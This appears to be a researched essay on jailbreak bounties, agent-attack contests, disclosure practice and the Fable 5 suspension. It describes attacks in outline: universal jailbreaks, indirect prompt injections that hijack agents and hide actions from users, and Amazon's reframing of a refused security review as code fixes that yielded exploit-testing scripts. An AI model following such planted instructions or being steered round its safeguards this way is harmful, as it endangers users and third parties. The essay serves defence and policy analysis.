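The best-documented jailbreak bounty tested a prototype of Anthropic's safeguard classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that the company invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000, depending on how many questions a jailbreak worked on. Anthropic counts 183 people as active participants.

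The usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" is a cautious estimate. Sharma and colleagues estimated an average of 4,720 hours from usage logs and testers' own reports, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

No report got all ten answers at even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and none got more than six at a similar level of detail. The testers therefore extracted some harmful information but didn't find a universal jailbreak. One report looked like a success at first, but the tester had benefited from a bug in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged it. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be a practical product.

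Willison was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Paying for narrower jailbreaks may also deter finders from posting or selling them, since a finder who gets little or nothing has more reason to do so.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 conversations with the model and spent about 3,700 hours on it. On the third day, the company announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to pass them all with a universal jailbreak.

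No entrant passed every level in the first five days, but then four did. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000, including extra prizes for the two who hadn't won the original ones. That comes to about $15 per hour of all participants' combined time, though 335 of them earned nothing.

Real attackers would have had a harder time. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a would-be poisoner has to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also didn't patch the classifiers during the week. On the other hand, a real attacker might keep trying for months rather than a week.

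Anthropic (2025) then ran an invitation-only programme that offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it hadn't yet released. The programme ended on May 18, 2025, and a successor tested the classifiers on Claude Opus 4. Before Fable 5's launch in June 2026, testers in another Anthropic programme spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still knew of none on June 30, when it announced a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that help with hacking.

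0DIN, a bounty programme that collects jailbreaks for many companies' models, claims it had eleven ways past Fable 5's safeguards before one made headlines that month. The two claims are compatible, since most jailbreaks work only on a narrow range of requests. 0DIN has a commercial reason to emphasise how many jailbreaks it has.

A bounty may go unclaimed even if the model has a universal jailbreak, because the reward is too small for the work involved. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues estimated at least $14,200 in API charges alone. A tester who pays that for a one-in-four chance of winning OpenAI's $50,000 would lose money on average, even without counting their time.

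### Why software flaws pay more

OpenAI pays much more for ordinary software flaws, such as one that exposes other customers' data. It raised its top reward from $20,000 in 2023 to $100,000 in March 2025. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that exceptional critical findings can now earn up to $172,000, which includes a base reward of up to $100,000 and bonuses for factors such as a high-quality report and a good record with the programme. Other critical flaws in core products have a base reward of up to $30,000.

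| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security (November 2026) | Software flaws | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, biology (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Universal jailbreaks | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, prototype classifiers | Universal jailbreaks | $15,000 |
| OpenAI, safety (March 2026) | Hijacked agents, leaked reasoning, ways around bans | $7,500 |

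Typical payments can be far below the maximum. When OpenAI's first programme opened in 2023, Fortune (2023) found that the average reward was $1,287.50 and that most were between $200 and $300.

OpenAI left jailbreaks out of that first programme because, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, problems with a model's safety aren't separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. An engineer can repair a faulty login page and test the repair, but a model that refuses one version of a request may answer the next. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) adds that severity scales assume a system has one correct behaviour. That assumption doesn't fit a chatbot, which can respond to the same message in many acceptable ways.

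This is a good reason not to pay for every report of a rude answer, but a weaker reason to ignore universal jailbreaks, which providers can at least make harder to use. OpenAI (2026) now excludes jailbreaks from its public safety programme, especially those that produce only bad language or information that anyone can find with a search engine. It pays for more serious ones through private campaigns.

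The public programme covers indirect prompt injection if the planted text can hijack a victim's agent at least half the time and cause harm. The journalist Tom Quinn puts the top reward at $7,500. The 50% rule saves staff from chasing one-off results, but an injection can be worth using at a much lower success rate. Suppose 10,000 agents read a page whose hidden instructions work 5% of the time. The attacker hijacks 500 agents, but someone who reports the same attack doesn't qualify for a reward.

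The programme also pays for reports of ways to get around account bans. Someone who sells replacement accounts could in principle make money by reporting their method, although $7,500 isn't much compared with the income from a large proxy network.

Google and Microsoft run older bounties, with rewards of up to $150,000 according to the website Liora. When Google opened a programme for AI flaws in October 2025, it told people to report harmful content through the product's feedback button. It did accept prompt injections that make an agent act against its user, for example by unlocking their front door. Microsoft's Copilot bounty has excluded injections that affect only the person typing them. Both companies pay for reports of flaws that could harm someone else's security, which leaves out most ordinary jailbreaks.

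GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, excludes more. It won't normally pay for reports of a prompt injection in content that a user chose to give an AI tool, because it considers trusting that content to be the user's decision. That makes sense if someone deliberately runs a stranger's program, but it is less convincing if they ask an agent to summarise a stranger's bug report. People use agents partly to find out what a document says before deciding whether to trust it. GitHub does want reports of attacks that get past its security controls without the victim having to trust anything malicious.

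### Public contests for attacking agents

Contests let people attack agents legally and award prizes to those who succeed. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, held two large ones in 2025 with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, in which people attacked 22 models through both direct chat and planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, in which people attacked 13 models using only planted text. They had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, hide it from the user.

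| | Agent contest, March–April 2025 | Injection contest, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per participant | About $86 | About $86 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

Contests collect attacks for a few dollars per success, far less than any of the bounties above, though many of the successes were variations on the same idea. The average participant earned $86 for up to a month's work, so most people must have had other reasons for taking part, such as enjoying it or hoping to get noticed.

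In the injection contest, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation before writing their attack and knew which action to aim for. Someone who plants text on a web page usually has neither advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for such attacks.

Attacks on strong models also tended to work on weaker ones. The researchers took the 44 attacks in their sample that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. A report sent to one provider could therefore help its competitors too, but a company running its own bounty has little reason to pay to help them. The contest organisers dealt with this by sending each company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and giving the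 British and American government institutes the full set.

Gray Swan has continued the injection contest, with several rounds in 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan has also organised a three-week public bounty for injections against agents in software that companies deploy. These agents are closer to what an attacker would target.

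Contests may keep some hobbyists away from live products, at least while they run, but they may also teach people to attack. Huntr runs one in which participants extract a secret from an assistant, and ranks the winners by how few tokens they used. In *Agent Red-Teaming*, Croft promotes the first Gray Swan contest as a glimpse of future security talent, but criminals can use the same skills. If one in 100 of the contest's roughly 2,000 participants later turned to crime, it would have helped train 20 attackers.

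No study seems to have followed participants to see what they do next. Their skill was very uneven. Dziemian and colleagues identified five attack templates that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of them each came from a single person. Offering those people jobs might prevent more attacks than offering prizes, and some of the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed would presumably accept.

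### Too many reports

AI has made it easy to write a plausible report about a flaw that doesn't exist. GitHub has seen a sharp rise in reports without proof of real harm, and says some other companies have closed their bounty programs. GitHub still welcomes the use of AI, as long as a person checks the result and includes a working demonstration.

In July 2026, GitHub (2026) divided its bounty into a public programme and an invitation-only one. A critical flaw earns $10,000 in the public programme and at least $30,000 in the other, while a low-severity flaw earns $250 and $1,000 respectively. Public rewards fell by at least half at every level, according to calculations in The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). People can qualify for the higher rates with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Newcomers get up to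 four submissions to establish a record.

This should reduce the number of bad reports, but it also makes reporting less attractive to someone with no reputation who has found their first serious flaw. That person may be more open to selling it than an established researcher. GitHub could avoid some of the problem by paying the higher rate for any critical finding with solid proof, whoever reports it.

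In November 2026, by contrast, OpenAI raised its rewards for reporting software flaws and gave larger bonuses to people with a good record. At the same time, it announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would test its systems alongside its own staff. Hiring a team avoids the flood of reports, but it gives anonymous jailbreakers no reason to report what they find.

Jailbreak reports should be easier to check than many software bug reports, because a program can send the reported prompt to the model and record the answer. Staff still need to decide whether the answer is dangerous, and they may need an expert to judge answers about biology.

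### Do reports take jailbreaks away from attackers?

Bug reports can reduce attacks even if no attacker submits one, because fixing a reported jailbreak forces anyone relying on it to find another. How much this helps depends on how many jailbreaks there are.

Duplicate reports offer a way to estimate that. Suppose two groups of testers search independently. One finds 20 jailbreaks, the other finds 30, and six are the same. If every jailbreak is equally easy to find, the total is about

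```
20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100
```

The groups found 44 different jailbreaks, so fixing them all would give the provider a 44% chance of disabling any particular jailbreak an attacker holds. If the groups had found only one jailbreak in common, the estimated total would be 600 and the chance about 8%. Duplicates annoy testers, who usually get nothing for them, but they suggest to the provider that fewer jailbreaks remain to be found.

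In practice, some jailbreaks are much easier to find than others, so this method tends to underestimate the total. But attackers will also tend to find the easy ones, so fixing those is more useful than the formula implies.

The injection contest suggests that many attacks are left to find. For each model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. But a single template accounted for 63 very similar attacks across 21 scenarios, so a provider that could block the template would prevent many successes at once.

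No published figures seem to show that hostile probing fell after a provider opened or enlarged a bounty. The programmes report hours spent, attempts made and flaws found, nearly all by people the organisers had invited to attack. Anthropic has run bounties for jailbreaks since 2024, and in September 2026 it still described sophisticated attackers as continuously testing its safeguards. There could have been more attackers without the bounties, but nobody has measured this.

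In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward and added a new model to the programme, so either could explain any change in probing. The application process could provide a better test. Applicants need an existing ChatGPT account, so if OpenAI had more qualified applicants than places, it could choose among them at random and then compare how often the ordinary accounts of accepted and rejected applicants triggered flags. This would still leave out attackers who would never apply.

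### Buying jailbreaks on black markets

A provider can also buy jailbreaks from people who don't want to report them. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the red team may buy jailbreaks to measure how well the safeguards work, but the developer could also patch the jailbreaks the team buys.

If a seller charges $50 for a jailbreak, a provider posing as an ordinary customer can buy a copy and patch it, which ruins the seller's remaining sales. If the provider instead offers $15,000 for exclusive rights, it pays the seller more than the market did and encourages others to search for jailbreaks. It also can't be sure that the seller hasn't kept a copy. Even the $50 goes to someone who may be a criminal, so a provider would want legal advice and perhaps an agreement with the police first.

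Some resellers, such as Kriminal.ai, add the jailbreak to each request and never show it to customers. The model's provider could still find it by subscribing, sending a request containing a unique phrase, and searching its own logs for that phrase. The matching log entry would show the added instructions and the account that sent the request. This works only if the provider keeps logs and the request reaches the provider's own systems with the phrase intact.

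A less risky way to do something similar is to accept reports from people who didn't discover the jailbreak themselves. Anthropic does this for universal biological-weapons jailbreaks posted on social media and other public forums, so a forum member who would never attack a model can still warn the company about someone who did.

Regular purchases would also give providers a record of black-market prices. A rising price could mean either that finders have started reporting jailbreaks instead of selling them or that better safeguards have made jailbreaks scarce. If prices rose soon after a provider increased its reward, while its safeguards stayed the same, that would be some of the first real evidence that bounties draw sellers away from the market.

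## What happens after a bypass is reported?

After paying for a reported jailbreak, the provider still has to block it, and someone has to decide who else should know and when to tell the public. Software companies have had decades to settle how to handle such reports, but AI companies are still arguing about it. In June 2026, one reported bypass took a leading model offline for nearly three weeks.

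### How software companies handle reported flaws

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the maker and keeps it secret for a limited time, called an embargo, while the maker writes a patch. Both sides can then publish. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can contact them all. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives the example of CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated reports since 1988. Embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, and no single company could suppress a finding indefinitely.

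The embargo gives the maker time to act, and its end gives the maker a reason to hurry.

Publishing a bypass after it has been fixed should be safer for models that run on a provider's own servers than for downloaded models or software that customers patch themselves. Attackers can study a software patch and go after customers who haven't installed it yet, whereas an update to a provider's safeguard classifier reaches every user at once.

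### Why jailbreaks fit this process badly

An embargo normally ends with a patch, but a provider may block one wording of a jailbreak and leave many others working. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't rule out making the remaining prompts very hard to find, which is all that deterrence by denial requires. But it means that the finder and the provider may never agree that a jailbreak is fixed.

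Google has argued that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing a jailbreak takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples, as Peng and colleagues did in an experiment. Each position seems right for some jailbreaks. A provider can probably block a popular role-playing prompt within days, but it can't do the same for an automated search that produces a new jailbreak each time.

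A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, as many of the attacks from the injection contest did. A finder who reports it through a bounty programme may be barred from warning the other companies. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose them without Anthropic's consent, even once they are resolved, and OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether either programme lets a finder tell a second provider. Leading companies have agreed to share such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders can't see how much they share.

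Some companies offer almost no way to report jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Even with those contacts, Gleave finds that companies dispute how serious a flaw is and set their own timetables for fixing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to the silence, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence.

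Disputes over how serious a bypass is are hard to avoid. A flaw that exposes a customer database is plainly serious, but a jailbroken answer might be dangerous, wrong or available in any textbook. The finder has a reason to call the answer dangerous, while the company grading it has a reason to decide that it is wrong or already widely available.

### Three weeks without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to prevent ordinary users from using the model to find and exploit flaws.

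Anthropic said at launch that it probably couldn't make any model immune to jailbreaks. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic's documentation gave the example of a jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute found for single exchanges within hours and extended to longer agent tasks within days.

Amazon researchers soon found another way past the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who founded Microsoft's first bug bounty and runs Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request and described it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5 for a security review of open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused. They then asked it to fix the code and, in several manual steps, turned its output into scripts for testing the fixes. Anthropic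 adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from other companies. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials.

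On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At about 1 p.m., they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick about this, Lutnick replied that it was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

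Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios that the company thought it had already solved the problem. According to the official, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, found the company's changes inadequate and pushed for more. The improved classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

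According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed in return to look for flaws in its own security, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to give them its new safeguards to test.

### Was the government right to worry?

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The worry was reasonable because Anthropic had kept the unrestricted model from the public over its hacking ability, and researchers had bypassed the restricted version's safeguards within days. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because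 none surpassed Mythos.

Officials may also have believed that the harm had already begun. Fortune (2026) repeats a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group of using the bypass. It isn't clear what evidence the government had. If the suspicion was correct, an embargo of several months would have been hard to defend.

The government and Anthropic also disagree about who was careless. An official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

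Anthropic defended itself mainly by comparing Fable 5 with weaker models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single exploit. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

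The comparison shows that Amazon's results gave attackers almost nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what the technique could do, because the researchers tried it on flaws they already knew about or had planted. To test whether the bypass gave users access to the skills that worried officials, someone would have to use it on code with flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such skills, but the company had a large financial interest in that answer.

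Moussouris objects to calling the technique a bypass. Defenders need a model to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and Luta Security argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they argued Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris acknowledges that colleagues signed without reading Amazon's report, so the number of signatures is better evidence of how much they valued the models than of anything about the bypass.

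The government's process is harder to defend than its concern. Anthropic says that officials gave it only verbal evidence and that Lutnick's letter contained no details of the danger. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress hadn't designed the powers it relied on for models that people use remotely. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some models may need export restrictions but wanted clear rules and consistent standards. An order to send all security-related coding requests to a weaker model might have addressed much of the concern while leaving Fable 5 available for everything else.

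The suspension kept attackers away from Fable 5, but they had alternatives. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris writes that Chinese developers who had been distilling Anthropic's models continued with GPT-5.5 and others. She gives no figures, but her account would fit the displacement seen elsewhere when one model becomes harder to use. She also complains that the new classifier interrupts routine defensive work.

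### What the next finder might learn

Amazon's researchers followed coordinated disclosure practice, but the shutdown resulted from a chief executive's conversation with the government, not from the report to Anthropic. Someone whose report a provider ignores, as xAI seems to have ignored Barton-Cooper's, may conclude that it is worth calling officials, though few independent researchers can reach the Treasury secretary.

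Others who find a bypass may decide not to report it. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", and some regretted that they never got to use Fable 5. A small security firm that relied on the model would have lost its own tool and annoyed its customers by reporting a bypass. It might keep quiet about a flaw that seemed minor, especially if it couldn't predict how officials would grade it.

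The episode also showed that a bypass can hurt a provider even if it gives attackers nothing useful. A rival could report a minor jailbreak in alarming terms, and a hostile group could look for one just to get a model withdrawn. There is no public evidence that any of the companies that called officials acted in bad faith. But the possible reward for probing is now larger, which makes probing harder to deter.

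Anthropic responded by making reporting easier. It promised to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and its new programme for hacking-related jailbreaks is unusually open. The programme pays nothing, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. They attribute this openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks is still closed. Another provider could instead use stricter agreements to keep reports away from officials.

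CNAS proposes a standing process run by CAISI and the NSA. Officials would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models across the industry, assess its severity and choose a response, which might range from a patch to cutting off public access. Trying Amazon's technique on other companies' models before June 12 would have given officials an independent check on Anthropic's main argument.

### Scoring a jailbreak from 0 to 4

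In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. CNAS had suggested four measures of its own a few days earlier, and the table compares the two proposals.

| Question about the jailbreak | Anthropic's axis | Closest CNAS axis |
|---|---|---|
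| How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| On how many different tasks or targets does it work? | Breadth of capability gain | Universality, which also covers subjects other than hacking |
| How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Ease of weaponisation | None |
| How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
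| Does it keep working through long conversations and agent tasks? | None | Depth |

A reviewer scores a jailbreak on each of Anthropic's axes and adds the scores. The total determines its level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer stops there and assigns CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack, which rates CJS-4, and a harmless database attack from common tutorials, which rates CJS-0.

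Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe. The same behaviour now scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would probably rate CJS-0, since weaker models could do the same things. The scale couldn't have settled any disagreement among officials about which tests to run, but by using it they would at least have seen that they were arguing about capability gain, which they could have tested directly.

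Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals an unknown critical flaw in popular software or if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, but they can't lower it. This prevents a provider from playing down an embarrassing result after adding up the scores. The provider can still give low scores in the first place, and a zero for capability gain would especially help it do so.

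Scoring discoverability gives finders an incentive to publish. A technique that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score zero on this axis, while a public one gets full marks. A finder who thinks a provider is responding too slowly can therefore raise the severity of their own jailbreak by posting it. The higher score is accurate, because a public jailbreak is more dangerous. But providers that use the scale to set priorities should also promise a prompt response to confidential reports, or finders will get faster responses by publishing.

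Software companies have already learned that severity scores can leave out important information. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and for years the US government based its repair deadlines on it. Resilient Cyber explains that the government has since replaced those rules with a method that takes more account of circumstances, including whether attackers are using a flaw. Anthropic's scale has a similar gap because none of its axes measures what the model can access. The same jailbreak matters much more on an agent that controls a company's servers than on a shop's chatbot.

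Resilient Cyber would also prefer an independent body to own the standard, since the companies drafting this one sell the models it will grade. It suggests OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader score for AI flaws. The article's author is a founding member of that project, but the argument about conflicts of interest is still valid.

Anthropic published the scale as an early draft and asked for criticism. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it and want other developers to join, but no other company seems to have announced that it grades jailbreaks this way.

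### Withhold the details, hold it back or publish at once

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) told Anthropic and OpenAI about its automated search before publishing it, which gave both companies time to build defences. UK AISI then described the general idea publicly but withheld its code, working jailbreaks and some details of the method. Waiting for a complete patch would have made little sense because the method was so general, and other companies also needed the warning.

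Withholding details makes a claim harder for outsiders to check. AISI partly solved this by having the affected companies confirm its main results. For instance, Anthropic agreed that the jailbreak would have met its bounty programme's definition of universal. A hobbyist can't easily get such confirmation, particularly if the provider doesn't reply to emails.

In June 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker with a large following, publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and later posted what were supposedly the model's hidden instructions. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied that Pliny's examples proved a real jailbreak and didn't confirm that the instructions were genuine. Even if genuine, leaked instructions would rate low on Anthropic's scale, because the company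 publishes its models' instructions and doesn't treat revealing them as a hacking risk.

In July, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak but did not publish the prompt. Withholding it keeps it from people who would misuse it, but the provider can't block the jailbreak without a copy, and nobody else can tell whether the claim is true. The announcement may also encourage others who are searching for one. Someone about to give up after 200 hours has a reason to continue if they believe a universal jailbreak exists.

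Publishing everything at once forces the provider to act, but also gives the jailbreak to anyone who wants it. Suppose 20 attackers already have a jailbreak. A private report leads to a fix in 30 days. A public post leads to a fix in two days, but 1,000 more people use the jailbreak before then:

```
private report: 20 × 30   = 600 person-days of use
public post:    1,020 × 2 = 2,040 person-days of use
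```

The private report is better in this invented example unless the provider takes more than 102 days to act. If the provider never replies, publication therefore looks responsible. But the calculation treats every day of use as equally harmful, which is wrong for a jailbreak that produces something like instructions for a chemical weapon. One person needs to save the instructions only once, and a later fix doesn't remove that copy. For such jailbreaks, a finder should probably keep the prompt private even if the provider is slow.

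Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose extending something close to AISI's approach to everyone. Finders would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but could describe their work in general terms once the bypass is fixed or a set period has passed. They could warn governments and other affected companies immediately. In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take in reports, grade them, tell every affected company and publish how long each one takes to fix its models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI also support public programmes for reporting bypasses, but warn that sorting the reports could take a lot of work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

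A small version of the clearinghouse already exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Providers don't have to respond to these reports. If a clearinghouse published each company's repair times, someone who found a jailbreak could at least judge whether a private report was likely to lead to a fix before deciding to post the jailbreak.

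## What do these measures cost good-faith testers?

Testers have to look for a jailbreak before they can report one, and looking often breaks the provider's rules. An attacker with a stolen card has little reason to care about being banned, but a good-faith tester may have only one account, in their own name, and need it for other work.

### What seven companies allowed

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account of this problem in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Most of these companies prohibited jailbreaking in their terms, even for research.

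A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from legal action, account suspension or both. Four of the companies offered partial safe harbours. Anthropic's and Meta's covered only traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, and each company kept "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Cohere allowed people to attack its model if they immediately reported any forbidden output. OpenAI added academic research on model safety to its safe harbour after reading a draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear.

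Testers who lost an account might never learn why. The review found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney), and only Google and Inflection gave users any real explanation of a block.

Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge how many there were or whether the companies had good reasons. They do describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, who showed with Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Replacement accounts soon cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

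Midjourney threatens legal action in its terms against anyone who knowingly infringes someone else's intellectual property and costs the company money. A company can reasonably object to people copying copyrighted images, but testers have to try to produce copies to find out whether a model will make them.

Fear of losing an account also affected what people studied, according to informal discussions that Longpre and coauthors had with each other and with colleagues. Some researchers waited until others had done similar work without getting into trouble. Some tested milder attacks than the ones that worried them most, or shared their results only with close contacts. Longpre and coauthors admit that the sample is skewed, because it leaves out people who avoided safety research altogether. It also consists largely of people who wanted the rules changed. The discussions are decent evidence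 that the rules discouraged some research, but they can't show how much.

OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but many researchers hesitated to test its models. Even an unlikely penalty may deter honest testers more than it deters criminals, because testers have more to lose and usually don't have a spare account.

### What has changed since 2024

When the paper came out in March 2024, its authors published an open letter asking for safe harbours. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by some of the same authors. The brief notes that leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

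The review found no appeals process at Anthropic, which now has one. The Copyright Office has reduced one of the legal worries, and anyone can now report a hacking-related jailbreak of Fable 5 to Anthropic. But a company that welcomes reports may still suspend a tester who is looking for problems.

There seems to be no newer review that compares companies' policies in the same detail. The Stanford brief said in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but it relied on the 2024 review. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also draws on earlier work when it says that companies implicitly threaten to ban researchers who expose flaws. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) still called for protection from both lawsuits and suspensions. These documents show that experts still considered the problem unsolved, but they add little new evidence about how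 often companies punish testers.

### Banned after taking apart a television

On October 23, 2026, a security researcher who posts as log4j reported that OpenAI had closed their account for "cyber abuse". Two days earlier, log4j had published details of reverse engineering a 2025 Samsung television. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) reports that the account held about $500 in credit. On November 3, log4j posted a screenshot of an email from OpenAI apologising, saying it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, and restoring access.

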